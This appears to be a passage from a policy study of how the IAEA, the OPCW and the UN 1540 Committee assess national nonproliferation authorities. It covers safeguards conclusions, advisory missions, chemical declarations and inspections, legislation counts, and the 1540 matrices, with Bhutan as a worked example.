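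The public part of the annual report normally leaves out this chapter, so outsiders know much less about later years. At the IAEA board's meeting in June 2026, the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna mentioned late and missing reports among the problems in the report for 2025, but gave no count. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives the number of states for which the agency drew its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. There were 75 in 2025, compared with 69 in 2019. The evaluation was still going on for 63 states that had the necessary agreements.

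The broader conclusion is not a verdict on the national authority, which can do its job well and still be unable to take inspectors to a site it cannot reach. Ukraine did not receive the conclusion for 2025 because conditions outside its control prevented the IAEA from verifying some of the material Ukraine had previously declared. In the statement where it noted this, the European Union also praised the Ukrainian authorities' cooperation.

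### Countries with very little nuclear material

About half of the states with safeguards agreements have little or no nuclear activity. Many of them have a small quantities protocol, an addition to the agreement that suspends most of its detailed procedures. This is sensible because a country whose only nuclear material is in a few hospital and university laboratories has little to account for.

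The original 1974 version of the protocol went further. It suspended the state's duty to send the IAEA a first report on all its nuclear material, along with the agency's right to carry out ad hoc and special inspections. The IAEA therefore could not check a state's claim that it had almost nothing to report. In 2005 the agency's board approved a new text that restored both the report and the inspections, and made the protocol unavailable to any state that has a nuclear facility or plans one. Each state had to agree to the change separately. By June 2025, according to the IAEA, 86 states had the new version in force and 13 still had the old one.

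The IAEA no longer draws any safeguards conclusion for states that still have the old version. In 2019, when 32 states had it, the agency still reported that declared material had remained in peaceful use in every state with a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol. The old text imposed the same limits then, but the IAEA has since decided that two decades was long enough for states to update it. The agency has also decided that it has no sound basis for a conclusion without a first report or a right to inspect.

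Even the new version of the small quantities protocol does little good if nobody in the country responds to the IAEA. In 2019, about 23 countries, a quarter of those with a protocol, had no responsive contact for safeguards matters. The risk from any one of them is small, because they have almost no nuclear material or industry. But a smuggler or a foreign company might choose such a country because no official there is looking, and the IAEA would have nobody to ask about a suspicious shipment.

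### An advisory mission, from request to follow-up

Any state with a safeguards agreement, even one with no significant nuclear activities, can ask the IAEA Safeguards and SSAC Advisory Service (ISSAS) to visit and give an outside opinion of its authority. The IAEA recommends applying a year ahead. After a state applies, the agency appoints a coordinator, who starts the approval process and helps choose a team leader. The head of the IAEA's safeguards department must approve the mission.

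The mission's organizers usually visit the country for two or three days, six to nine months before the mission. They agree with the national authority on which parts of the system the team will review, which plants it will visit and what information must remain confidential. The authority then writes a self-assessment describing, for each subject under review, how it meets the IAEA's guidance, where it falls short and what it is doing about the gaps, including any money or staff it has committed. The team receives the self-assessment and the relevant laws and procedures at least two months before it arrives.

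The team usually has four to seven members, some from the IAEA and some from other countries' authorities or similar bodies. One is a safeguards inspector from a section that does not cover the host country. The mission lasts three to seven working days. Team members read documents, interview officials and plant staff, and watch people at work, including national inspectors. The guidelines describe an interview as an exchange of views rather than an interrogation, and the team does not attribute opinions to individuals in its report.

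Before leaving, the team presents its findings to the authority. A draft report follows within about a month, and the authority has another month to correct factual errors, but it cannot have the recommendations changed at that stage. A "recommendation" must be based on the state's agreements or the IAEA's main guidance, while a "suggestion" may draw on the team's own experience. The final report goes to the government within three months of the mission, and the government decides whether anyone outside the process may read it. The report includes an action plan with agreed deadlines, which the IAEA ideally reviews with the state every year. The state can also ask for a follow-up mission, usually two to four years later.

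The IAEA stresses that the mission "is not a safeguards inspection". The host country has a year's notice and a say in the choice of plants, and it selects the organisations whose staff the team will interview. An authority that performs badly at only one plant could steer the team away from it. The team also does not re-measure a random sample of containers that national inspectors have already checked, which would be the most direct test of those inspectors' work.

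An official who expects help from an advisory mission may admit that the database is broken or that two of the five inspectors have resigned, which a routine inspection might never reveal. But the state takes some risk by being candid. According to the IAEA's guidelines, the technical capabilities of a state's system can affect how much verification the state faces, and the IAEA staff responsible for the country take part in following up the mission's action plan. A government with serious problems may therefore prefer not to invite a mission, so the countries that have hosted one are unlikely to be typical.

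The IAEA has also conducted few ISSAS missions: 24 in 23 countries from 2004 to 2021, or about 1.4 a year. At that rate, it would need more than 130 years to visit each of the roughly 190 states with safeguards agreements once. ISSAS can help a willing authority improve, but the agency could not use it to monitor authorities in general. For that, it relies on what its staff learn through routine work. They record this in a questionnaire for each country, which helps them assess the authority's performance and decide where to offer help.

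### COMPASS

The IAEA's COMPASS programme helps a few countries at a time build up their authorities and accounting systems, since advice is of limited use to an office without the people to follow it. Its pilot phase ended in 2023, and a new round began in January 2024 with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. The IAEA counted 20 activities under the programme in the year to June 2025, including two joint reviews of national regulations, two training courses and a practice inspection. That year Bolivia and Cameroon also received ISSAS missions, which the IAEA uses in the programme to find out what each country needs. Seventeen states and the European Commission support the work.

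The number of courses and reviews measures how much help the agency gave, not whether it worked. The IAEA can find this out more easily than most donors, because it will later receive these countries' reports and can check whether they arrive on time and match its inspectors' findings. If Ghana's inventory listings contain fewer errors in 2027 than they did in 2023, that would be decent evidence that the programme had some effect, although the agency would have to rule out other causes, such as a change of staff at the plant.

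COMPASS can help show whether a state is unable or unwilling to enforce the rules, but only if its government accepts help, and a government with something to hide may not accept it.

### Euratom and ABACC

In some countries, a regional body also inspects the plants. The Hiroshima Report's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) describes the two main examples. Members of the European Union accept safeguards from Euratom, the European nuclear community, as well as from the IAEA. Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's plants through a joint agency called ABACC.

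Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission. Under the 1957 Euratom treaty, operators send their nuclear material accounts to the Commission, which can penalise companies that break the rules. The IAEA has no such power over companies. When Britain left Euratom, it had to build a national system to replace the Commission's inspections, and its nuclear regulator, ONR, took on the job. ABACC, which Brazil and Argentina set up in 1991, sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants.

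Both arrangements address a gap in paragraph 81(b), under which an authority can be independent of the operators but not of its own government. An Argentine minister can put pressure on an Argentine regulator but has little influence over a Brazilian inspector. To falsify the accounts, a government would have to deceive inspectors from another country or persuade that country's government to join in. Mirror data are also hard to falsify without deceiving another country or getting its help.

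The protection is weaker when the governments want the same thing. Neighbours who once suspected each other may both want to protect the designs of their enrichment plants, or to avoid embarrassment before a vote on nuclear exports. Members of a larger group such as the European Union have more varied interests, so they would find it harder to keep an agreement secret. But the Commission also depends on its member states for money and political support, and an outsider might doubt that it would pursue a powerful member as eagerly as a small one. A check by the IAEA is therefore still useful to countries outside the region.

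The drawback is that two sets of international inspectors may end up counting the same containers. The second count adds more when the two bodies' methods are more independent. Suppose each has a 60% chance of detecting a particular diversion. If they choose different containers and use different instruments, the chance that at least one of them detects it is 1 − 0.4², or 84%, but if both rely on the same camera and the same sample, the chance remains 60%.

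In practice, the IAEA and the regional bodies share a good deal of technology. The IAEA and the European Commission jointly developed software for reviewing data from safeguards equipment, and in the year to June 2025 the agency approved it for more than 20 additional facilities. They are also working on a system to process monitoring data in near real time at the repository Finland is building for used reactor fuel. The Finnish national authority is involved there too. Sharing avoids some duplication, but a fault in a shared system could mislead every inspectorate that uses it. Sharing is safest where each body can test the equipment itself and takes its own samples.

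A regional body thus adds most when a single government is trying to cheat, and least when it repeats the IAEA's work with the same tools. The IAEA does not treat either body as a substitute for its own inspectors. It considers a regional system's technical capabilities under the same state-specific factor as a national system's, and it still draws its own conclusion about every country in the region.

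## How the OPCW oversees National Authorities

The OPCW has less to measure than the IAEA. Factories use up controlled chemicals by the tonne in making inks, pesticides and plastics, so an inspector cannot weigh the same batch again a year later. The OPCW also does not keep a running account of a country's chemicals, as the IAEA does for plutonium. It first checks whether each state's law gives its National Authority the powers it would need. Factory inspections and trade figures then provide some indirect evidence of how well the authority works.

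### The treaty's demands on law and industry

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to forbid everyone on its territory to do what the treaty forbids governments to do, such as making or stockpiling chemical weapons, and to punish offenders under its criminal law. The penalties must also apply to its citizens abroad. Each state must set up or designate a National Authority to deal with the OPCW and other parties to the treaty, and must inform the OPCW of the laws and administrative measures it adopts.

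Article VI, which deals with legitimate chemistry, says that a state must ensure that people on its territory make, keep, trade and use toxic chemicals and their precursors only for purposes the treaty allows. To do this, the state has to regulate and oversee these activities, as noted in *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from VERTIC, a London organisation that helps governments draft such laws.

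The annual declarations cover only part of a National Authority's responsibilities. Companies report chemicals on three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, while Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with more industrial uses. Companies also report large-scale production of "discrete organic chemicals", a very broad class of carbon compounds, because some plants that make them could also make weapons agents. Chlorine belongs to none of these groups, although armies have used it as a weapon since 1915. The National Authority must still prevent its misuse, and the OPCW cannot tell from the declarations how well it does so.

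### From a company's return to an inspection

A hypothetical British ink company that used 12 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, a solvent that can also be used to make mustard gas, would be handling a Schedule 2 chemical. Under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, it would have to give the government the information it asks for and let OPCW inspectors onto the site. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which includes the UK's National Authority, describes the procedure in its *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

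The company files two returns through a secure online database, one forecasting how much thiodiglycol it will use next year and the other reporting how much it used last year. The National Authority combines these figures with those of other companies and sends them to the OPCW. The forecast for Schedules 2 and 3 is due at least 60 days before the year begins, and the report on the past year is due within 90 days after that year ends.

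The more thiodiglycol the company uses, the more the OPCW learns about it. The treaty requires states to declare any site that uses more than 1 tonne a year of a chemical in thiodiglycol's part of Schedule 2, and the OPCW can routinely inspect sites that use more than 10 tonnes. At 12 tonnes, the state must declare the ink factory and the OPCW may inspect it. At 5 tonnes, the state would still have to declare the factory, but it would face no routine inspection. At 500 kg, the state would report the factory's use only as part of a national total, and only the National Authority would know that the company had the chemical.

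All this depends on the company sending in a return. If it has never heard of the Act or chooses not to report, the National Authority has to find it without the OPCW's involvement, perhaps through customs records or a chemical supplier's customer list.

If the OPCW selects the factory, it must give at least 48 hours' notice, and the inspectors may stay for up to 96 hours. Officials from the National Authority meet and escort them. The inspectors compare the company's records with the declaration, tour the plant and sometimes take samples. They check whether the quantities are right, whether anyone has diverted the solvent to a forbidden use, and whether the plant makes anything on Schedule 1. If invoices showed that the company had bought 20 tonnes, and its ink production and remaining stock accounted for only 12, the inspectors would ask about the other 8.

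Before leaving, the inspectors review their preliminary findings with the officials and the company. They then write a final report, which must reach the OPCW's Director-General within 30 days of the inspection. The state can attach comments to the report. If the report leaves something uncertain, the Director-General asks the state to clarify it. If the state cannot, or if the facts suggest a breach of the treaty, the matter goes to the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. The OPCW deals with the government throughout and cannot fine the ink company.

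### British returns, licences and inspections in 2025

The UK's National Authority deals with about 350 organisations a year. In 2025, one of them reported past activity with Schedule 1 chemicals above the declaration threshold, nine reported Schedule 2 chemicals and none reported Schedule 3 chemicals. Producers of discrete organic chemicals, which must report if they make more than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if the compounds contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, submitted 66 returns. The largest number, 253, came from organisations that had handled Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals in quantities too small for an individual declaration. An organisation may appear in more than one group.

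The OPCW receives the figures from those 253 organisations only as national totals. It cannot tell from a total whether the National Authority left out a university laboratory or copied a number wrongly, so the National Authority's check is the only one for most British users of scheduled chemicals.

Schedule 1 chemicals have much tighter controls, since anyone who makes, keeps or uses them needs a licence unless an exemption applies. Eleven organisations received individual licences in 2025 for pharmaceutical, medical or research work, and two of these licences allowed production. One consignment of a Schedule 1 chemical entered the UK from another party to the treaty, and the UK notified the OPCW in advance.

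The OPCW carried out five inspections in the UK that year. Three were at factories that made discrete organic chemicals, and inspectors took and analysed samples at one of them. The other two were at the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down, which has the country's declared Schedule 1 facility and a store where staff destroy old chemical weapons. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, the inspections left no unresolved issues, and the OPCW acknowledged "first-class co-operation" at every site.

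The OPCW rarely visits any one company. From 2021 to 2025 it made 16 inspections at British producers of discrete organic chemicals, which numbered about 70 in a typical year. At that rate, each would receive a visit about once every 22 years. Inspectors made six visits to users and producers of Schedule 2 chemicals, or about one every eight years for each organisation. The pandemic reduced the numbers at the start of this period, but the OPCW's programme is small even at its usual size of 241 industry inspections a year for the world's declared chemical industry. It planned 200 a year for 2024 and 2025.

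The British annual report gives no figures for the National Authority's own site visits, companies that failed to send a return, or prosecutions. It gives 18 March 2025 as the date the department sent its declaration for 2024, and the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists the same date for the UK. The two documents confirm that the UK met the deadline, but not that every company that should have reported did so.

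### The seven initial measures

The OPCW checks national laws much more widely than it checks factories, because it can review every member's laws from an office in The Hague. In October 2003, six years after the treaty took effect, about 60% of parties had told the OPCW about their national measures, and only about a third had reported laws that covered all the key areas. The parties adopted an action plan to address these shortfalls and asked every state to submit the full text of its legislation.

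In 2013 they replaced their criteria for judging progress, which they considered obsolete, with seven "initial measures". These are the minimum for a state with no chemical weapons and no chemical plants it must declare. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) gives how many states had reported each measure in full by 31 July 2025. For measures with several parts, the table shows a range or two separate figures.

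| Initial measure | What it does | States reporting it in full |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Gives terms such as "chemical weapon" and "precursor" their treaty meaning in domestic law | 139 to 148, depending on the term |
| Control of chemicals | Regulates scheduled and toxic chemicals and makes companies report imports and exports | 133 to 136 for reporting, depending on the schedule |
| Prohibitions | Forbids people and companies to do what the treaty bans | 153 for chemical weapons, 140 for banned dealings in scheduled chemicals |
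| Penalties | Punishes those who break the prohibitions | 150 and 139 for the same two groups |
| Reach abroad | Applies the criminal law to the state's citizens in other countries | 132 |
| Power to make regulations | Lets ministries issue detailed rules under the law | 142 |
| National Authority | Creates or designates the office that deals with the OPCW | 192 |

Somalia was the only one of the 193 parties without a National Authority. Some implementing legislation had been reported by 166 states, including 130 whose legislation covered all seven measures. The other 27 parties had either reported that they had no law yet or sent no information. By March 2026, the OPCW (2026) counted 131 states with all the measures, 36 with some and 26 with none reported.

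This is a large improvement on 2003, although the two years can't be compared exactly because the criteria have changed. Recent progress has been slow. The number of states that covered every measure was 107 in 2013, and the OPCW (2021) put it at 118 eight years later. From 2013 to 2025 it rose by about two a year, and at that pace the remaining 63 states would need more than 30 years.

Most of the delay seems to come from neglect and lack of resources. The OPCW mentions governments with more pressing business, elections that bring in ministers who have never heard of the treaty, frequent staff changes and a shortage of people who can draft the law. Of the 27 states with no reported law, 25 had told the OPCW that they had a draft, though some drafts had stalled for years. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia had abandoned theirs and planned to start again. Poverty explains only part of the delay,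 since Andorra, Iceland and San Marino also had incomplete laws, while every state in Eastern Europe had covered all seven measures.

The OPCW can help a country pass a bill that is nearly ready. In July 2025 it invited a delegation from the Marshall Islands, including three members of parliament, to its headquarters for three days of meetings about their draft law. The country adopted the law in September.

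### Self-reported legislation

The main weakness of this check is that it is, in the OPCW's own words, "based on self-reporting". Each year the OPCW asks states to fill in a table of their measures. If a state does not answer, its previous rating generally stands. In 2025, 136 states replied, the second-highest number ever and up from 53 in 2014. But only 9 of the 27 states without reported legislation (a third) replied, compared with about three-quarters of the states that had reported a law.

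Ratings can therefore last a long time. Kiribati and Niue are counted among the 130 states with complete legislation based on information from 2010, three years before the parties agreed on the seven measures. Their laws may be good, but either country could have amended or repealed them since 2010 without the OPCW knowing.

Several states have told the OPCW that they lack a full picture of their own laws on the subject, sometimes because other ministries do not tell the National Authority about changes. In some years a state has reported fewer measures than before. The OPCW (2022) went through the legal texts with such states, corrected their entries, and attributed the confusion largely to poor government record-keeping. Since 2020 states have been able to answer through an online platform that displays their earlier answers, which makes contradictions easier to notice.

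The OPCW can also check what governments report by reading their laws, which does not require permission to visit. By July 2025, 159 states had sent it the text of some or all of their measures. The OPCW has to repeat this check when the treaty's requirements change. In November 2019, the parties added Novichok nerve agents and some other chemicals to Schedule 1, with effect from June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm that only 82 states had laws that reflected the change, including states where it took effect automatically. It therefore had no such confirmation for at least 48 of the 130 states whose legislation it rated as complete. If a country's law still reproduces the old list, a laboratory there might be able to make one of the newly listed agents without the licence that the treaty requires, although using it as a weapon would still be a crime.

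### Inspections at declared plants

An OPCW inspection provides evidence that a statute cannot. If inspectors find that a factory's records, equipment and samples match its declaration, the company reported honestly and the National Authority passed on its figures correctly. If this happens at site after site, the authority is probably handling the companies it knows about fairly well.

However, the inspectors choose from a list that the National Authority supplied, which limits what they can learn. Suppose a country has 100 plants that should be declared, but the owners of ten do not report them. A diligent National Authority looks for the missing ten, finds six and declares 96 plants. A lazy one does not look and declares 90. In either case, the OPCW inspects five plants from the list and finds everything in order, so the inspection results do not distinguish the two authorities.

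More inspections of declared plants would not change that. An inspector might find a clue, such as an invoice to a customer that had declared nothing. That could expose one company, but the number of others would remain unknown. Any party can demand a challenge inspection at an undeclared site, but it first needs a reason to suspect that site.

A government itself may also omit things from its declaration. The OPCW, for example, has consistently reported that Syria's initial declaration was neither accurate nor complete. Inspecting the declared sites reveals little about the rest of the country.

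The prospect of a visit probably helps keep declared companies honest, but a company outside the system doesn't expect one, and may stay outside partly for that reason.

### Import and export records

Trade figures can sometimes reveal a company that is missing from the list. Each party declares how much of every Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical it imported from and exported to each country, so the OPCW can compare the exporter's figure with the importer's. For Schedule 1 chemicals, both governments must also notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a transfer. The IAEA uses the same kind of mirror data for shipments of nuclear material.

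If one country declares that it exported 120 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to another, and the second country declares importing only 80, the OPCW calls the gap a transfer discrepancy. The missing 40 tonnes may have left port in December and arrived in January, so the two countries recorded them under different years. One customs service may have counted a mixture that the other treated as exempt. The importer may have sent the goods on to a third country, or a company may have bought 40 tonnes without reporting it.

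Two countries' totals can also differ because their reporting rules differ. The UK asks companies to report Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in any quantity. If a trading partner ignores small consignments, its totals will not match the UK's even when every company has obeyed the law in its own country.

The two National Authorities have to resolve a discrepancy by tracing the figures back to individual companies, which takes time and depends on good customs records. They find this hard enough that the OPCW runs regular training on it. In October 2024 the OPCW (2025) brought together 28 people from 16 countries in Madrid to compare ways of finding and resolving discrepancies. It then held workshops in Muscat in January 2025 and Mexico City in May, where specialists from the World Customs Organization also took part. Because so many discrepancies have ordinary causes, officials may be slow to recognise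 one that does not.

The number or tonnage of discrepancies is also a poor measure of enforcement unless the ordinary causes can be removed first. A large trading country will have more discrepancies than a small one because it has more shipments to compare. A gap of 40 tonnes could come from one serious diversion or from a hundred harmless differences in how two customs services classify paint additives.

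Still, the comparison can test whether a National Authority's list of companies is complete, which inspections cannot. If the importing country's National Authority finds that the missing 40 tonnes went to a company it had never heard of, it has used a record kept abroad to find a gap in its own list. The comparison could also produce a rough score. If a country's trading partners report selling it 400 tonnes of a chemical and its own declaration includes 340, the National Authority has captured 85% of the trade, once officials have allowed for differences in timing and classification.

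That score would measure how well the authority catches careless companies, such as those that buy openly from suppliers who file honest returns. Two governments' figures also match when neither records a shipment, so someone who wants the chemical for a weapon could avoid creating a mismatch by smuggling it, ordering it under a false description or making it at home.

One side of the comparison is often missing. By July 2025, only 134 states had reported rules that fully covered the declaration of Schedule 3 transfers. For 2024, 90 states declared activities to the OPCW, 11 declared that they had none, and the other 92 did not file a declaration. Many of those 92 probably had nothing to declare, but some may have had importers that their National Authority had not found.

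Calculating what share of undeclared violators a National Authority catches requires knowing how many there are, including those it misses. Inspections and trade figures do not provide that number.

### Whether counting laws rewards paperwork

The seven measures the OPCW counts do not include a minimum number of staff, a budget or any inspections. A government could therefore move into the OPCW's top category by adapting a neighbour's statute and naming a foreign ministry official as the National Authority, without sending anyone to a factory. Critics can reasonably object that this count rewards compliance on paper, and that a small government may assign its few available officials to drafting legislation when it needs them at the port.

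Without a law against breaking the treaty, nobody can be prosecuted for doing so. In July 2025, 43 states had not reported full criminal penalties for breaking the treaty's main prohibitions. If police in one of them found a man assembling the ingredients for sarin, prosecutors would have to find another offence that fitted, such as illegal possession of poisons. There might not be one, and they could not charge him with murder unless he had killed someone. A National Authority without legal powers also has to rely on companies to supply their figures voluntarily, and it cannot guarantee OPCW inspectors access to plants. Among states that had reported on the further measures needed where there are declarable plants, 118 had laws that fully provided for inspectors' access.

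Even so, a National Authority's performance can differ from what its country's legislation would suggest. Kenya had no implementing legislation in July 2025, yet its National Authority filed on time for 2024 and 2025. Turkmenistan, which the OPCW lists as having covered all seven measures, filed its declaration for 2024 in November 2025, almost eight months late. These two cases do not establish a general pattern, and a declaration filed on time may still be incomplete.

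Of the 90 states with activities to declare for 2024, 21 missed the deadline, nearly the same share as the year before, when 77% filed on time (OPCW, 2025). Of those 21, Belgium filed a day late and Kuwait almost a year late. We can infer almost nothing about a National Authority from a one-day delay, but a year's delay suggests that it has trouble collecting its companies' figures or that nobody there treats the task as urgent.

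The objection would be stronger if states gained something valuable from being counted in the top category, for instance if chemical exporters sold only to those countries. At present, a state with complete legislation gains little beyond a better entry in a table, so it has little reason to pass a law it intends to ignore.

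## How Resolution 1540 is overseen without inspectors

The 1540 Committee oversees a wider range of national controls than the OPCW does, in all 193 member states of the United Nations. It works almost entirely from official documents, most of them written by the governments concerned. When the OPCW rates a country's laws, it can also look at factory inspections and trade figures, but the Committee has no such second source.

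### What the Security Council required in 2004

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council make decisions that bind every member. Paragraph 1 forbids states from supporting any non-state actor that tries to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A non-state actor is any person or organisation acting without a state's lawful authority, such as a terrorist group, a smuggler or a rogue company. Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, possessing, transporting or using these weapons, and from helping or paying someone else to do so.

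Paragraph 3 covers the materials, equipment and technology that someone could use to make the weapons. States must account for these items, secure and physically protect them, and police their borders against smuggling and illegal brokering. They must also control exports, which includes checking who will end up using the goods and monitoring cargo that only changes ships in their ports.

The laws and controls have to be "appropriate effective", a phrase that appears five times in these two paragraphs but is not among the three terms defined at the end of the resolution. "Appropriate" suggests that a landlocked country without a chemical industry may do less than one with a busy container port, while "effective" suggests that the controls have to work, whatever the country's size. If two officials license all of a state's sensitive exports and have refused one application in five years, a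 critic could call the controls ineffective, and the government could reply that they are appropriate for a small economy. The text gives the Committee no way to settle the argument, whereas an IAEA inspector can refer to 8 kg of plutonium and an OPCW inspector to a threshold in tonnes.

Each government even has some say over which goods are covered. The resolution applies to items listed in "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or on national control lists, but it only recommends that states have national lists.

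The Council also set up the 1540 Committee, made up of its own fifteen members, initially for two years. It has renewed the Committee several times. The latest renewal, covered by the trade journal WorldECR in *Resolution 1540 renewal 'shows Security Council flexibility'* (2022), runs for ten years, to 30 November 2032.

### The 1540 matrix

Since 2005 the Committee has kept a table for each state, called the 1540 matrix, with a row for each element of the resolution. Most rows have one set of columns for national law and another for penalties and enforcement, each with separate columns for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

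According to the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices*, the Group of Experts, a small staff that works for the Committee, prepares each state's table. The experts rely mainly on the state's own reports and add other official information, including what the government has told bodies such as the IAEA. The state then comments on the draft and can add to it. Once the experts and the state agree on the contents, the Committee approves the table and publishes it on its website if the state consents.

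The experts have four ways to mark a cell:

- X means that the Committee considers that the state has taken the required steps, or that the state has pointed to a specific law or official practice. It does not mean that the state has met the obligation in full.
- A question mark means that the measures cited may be irrelevant or incomplete.
- NA means that the state has specified, in a legally binding instrument, that it has no such materials or facilities.
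- A blank means that the Committee has too little information to enter anything else.

A blank may therefore mean that a state has no law, or that it has a good one but never mentioned it.

The Committee describes the matrices as "not a tool for measuring compliance". It uses them to arrange help and to talk with governments, and no number of blanks counts as a violation. Officials have less reason to hide a gap if admitting it leads to an offer of training. The International Peace Institute (2012), a research organisation in New York, credited the matrices with helping the Committee find where states needed technical assistance. It also quoted the experts' observation that states had begun to use the matrix as a format for their own reports. That makes the reports easier to process, but a government that writes to fit the table will probably leave out whatever the table has no row for, such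 as how many licences it refused or smugglers it prosecuted.

### Reading Bhutan's matrix

Bhutan, a small Himalayan country, reported to the Committee in 2009 and 2013. The 1540 Committee (2020) approved its current published matrix in December 2020. These are some of the rows:

| Subject | National law | Enforcement and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Making weapons | X for all three types | X for all three types |
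| Possessing weapons | X for chemical and biological, blank for nuclear | X for all three types |
| Transporting weapons | Blank | Blank |
| Accounting for materials in production | X for nuclear, ? for chemical and biological | ? for all three types |
| Border control against smuggling | X for all three types | X for all three types |
| Export control law | ? for all three types | ? for all three types |
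| Licensing, control lists, end-user controls | Blank | Blank |

Bhutan's entry on making weapons cites enough law for a prosecutor to charge someone caught building one. The law columns cite the constitution and the laws by which Bhutan ratified the weapons treaties, and the penalty columns cite articles of the penal code that provide for life imprisonment.

The row on possession shows a penalty for possessing a nuclear weapon but no law against it. A penalty implies a prohibition, so the blank cell probably reflects how the experts sorted their sources. Anyone who counted the filled cells would still record a gap in Bhutan's law.

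The X for nuclear accounting is based on a general environmental law about hazardous substances and on Bhutan's 1989 safeguards agreement with the IAEA. That agreement included the original version of the small quantities protocol, and the matrix does not show whether Bhutan has since accepted the stricter 2005 version. If it hasn't, the X represents an arrangement so limited that the IAEA no longer draws a conclusion from it. The entry for a national nuclear regulator is blank.

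In the matrix's rows on trade, border control has an X throughout because Bhutan's Customs Act of 2017 lets officers search cargo, seize it and detain people. But the matrix shows no list of goods that need an export licence and no office that would issue one. A customs officer could open a crate of laboratory equipment and have no rule for deciding whether it may leave the country. The Act is four years newer than Bhutan's last report, so either the experts found it themselves or the government supplied it when it reviewed the draft.

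A filled cell usually shows only that a law exists, which is the weakest grade of evidence about enforcement, much like the OPCW's initial measures. The enforcement columns go slightly further, since they cover penalties and sometimes name the agencies responsible, in Bhutan's case the customs department and the police. They do not show how many officers those agencies have or what the officers do. An X can also rest on official practice, so the experts could in principle enter a record of seizures or trials, but Bhutan's matrix cites none.

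### The results of the 2022 review

The Committee carried out comprehensive reviews in 2009, 2016 and 2022, using the information in the matrices. In the 2022 review, it singled out export controls as an area where many states needed to do more. *Export Controls over Biological Weapons-Related Materials in Africa* (Walsh and Drobysz, 2024) reports that states had only about 5% fewer border and export measures for biological materials than for nuclear and chemical ones. In the UN's Africa Group, implementation across all measures rose from 30% in 2016 to 38% in 2022.

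A gap of 5% seems small for biological materials, which have no international inspectorate, perhaps because a count of measures gives a narrow rule the same weight as a thorough one. Walsh and Drobysz used a database of national laws to look more closely at biological export controls in 25 African states. They found a licence or other control on exports in 80% of them, or 20 states. But many of these rules were in laws on health, the environment or genetically modified organisms, and covered only a few of the items that matter for weapons. Just under 40% of the states had a list of controlled items, and only 8%, or two states, required end-user certification, a document that identifies who will use the goods. A state could be among the 20 because it requires a permit to export modified seeds, even if a dealer there could ship a dangerous culture abroad without permission.

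The rise in Africa is also hard to interpret. The Committee approved a new matrix template in 2017, between the two reviews, partly to reduce the number of fields. Unless it recalculated the 2016 figures to match, some of the rise may come from the new template. Governments may also have reported old laws for the first time.

Some export control officials are dissatisfied with this sort of count. At a forum that Japan and the Philippines held in Manila in March 2026, a recurring message was that licensing procedures and control lists alone are no longer enough to measure a system's effectiveness, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The officials wanted to know how well the system worked in practice, for example how early it identified risks.

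### How the Committee has worked since 2024

According to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025), 185 states had sent the Committee a first report by August 2025 and eight had not. The Committee wrote to the eight again that September, but eight still had not reported in March 2026. In 2004 the Council had only "called upon" states to report, which is weaker than the "decides" it used for the laws it required them to adopt.

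Old reports are a bigger problem than missing ones. By August 2025, 185 states had sent a total of 539 reports. After its first report, the average state had sent fewer than two updates in two decades. Only two states sent additional information between March 2024 and August 2025. Liberia's last report dates from 2013. A matrix based on a report that old may list offices that have closed and omit newer laws.

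The Committee can do little about this on its own initiative. Its members and experts visited four states in the year to October 2025, all by invitation, to help them write or review voluntary plans for carrying out the resolution. It also matches states that need help with those that offer it. By June 2025 it had 33 requests for matching from 24 states, while 46 states and 20 international organisations had offered assistance. Even so, several Council members complained in 2026 that developing countries still had limited access to help.

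Disagreement among the members slows the work further. Proposals from the Group of Experts go ahead only if no Committee member objects, so any of the fifteen members can block them. In 2025 the Council did not appoint a chair until 29 May, and six versions of the year's work programme failed. The Committee held four formal meetings that year, down from seven in 2024. At the Council's August meeting, summarised in the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*, the United States accused Russia of keeping the experts away from training events and conferences, and blamed China for blocking the work programme. China rejected the charge, and Russia objected to giving the Committee any functions of "control and oversight", which it considers outside the mandate.

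In mid-March 2026 the Committee again had no chair, and only six of the nine expert posts were filled, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council. Whichever country held the Council's monthly presidency stood in as chair. Britain, the vice-chair, did get a work programme for 2026 adopted after a single draft. The British diplomat responsible told UNODA that her team had deliberately avoided subjects that could cause disagreement. In June 2026 she was still calling for chairs to be appointed quickly and for the empty expert posts to be filled.

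These delays matter because the Committee has to complete its next comprehensive review by December 2027. It agreed on a procedure in December 2025 and has begun to update the matrices, asking states to send new information by the end of May 2026. Each of the six experts has about 32 countries to cover. They are using the 2017 template, and South Korea has asked the Committee to consider whether the template is still up to date with new technology.

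In September 2025, twenty-one years after the resolution, the Committee approved its first voluntary technical guide, on export controls. According to the 1540 Committee (2025), the guide covers legislation, licensing and control lists, the same subjects on which Bhutan's matrix has question marks or blanks. It gives governments some idea of what "appropriate effective" export controls might include, and could make the experts' judgements easier. Because the guide is voluntary, the Committee can't treat a departure from it as a breach.

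### The dispute over legislating for every state

A state normally takes on arms control obligations by negotiating and ratifying a treaty. With Resolution 1540, the fifteen governments on the Security Council placed all other states under a permanent duty to pass criminal and commercial laws. The vote was unanimous, but the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will writes in *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* that the resolution was "not easily adopted". More than a third of the UN's members took part in an open debate six days before the vote.

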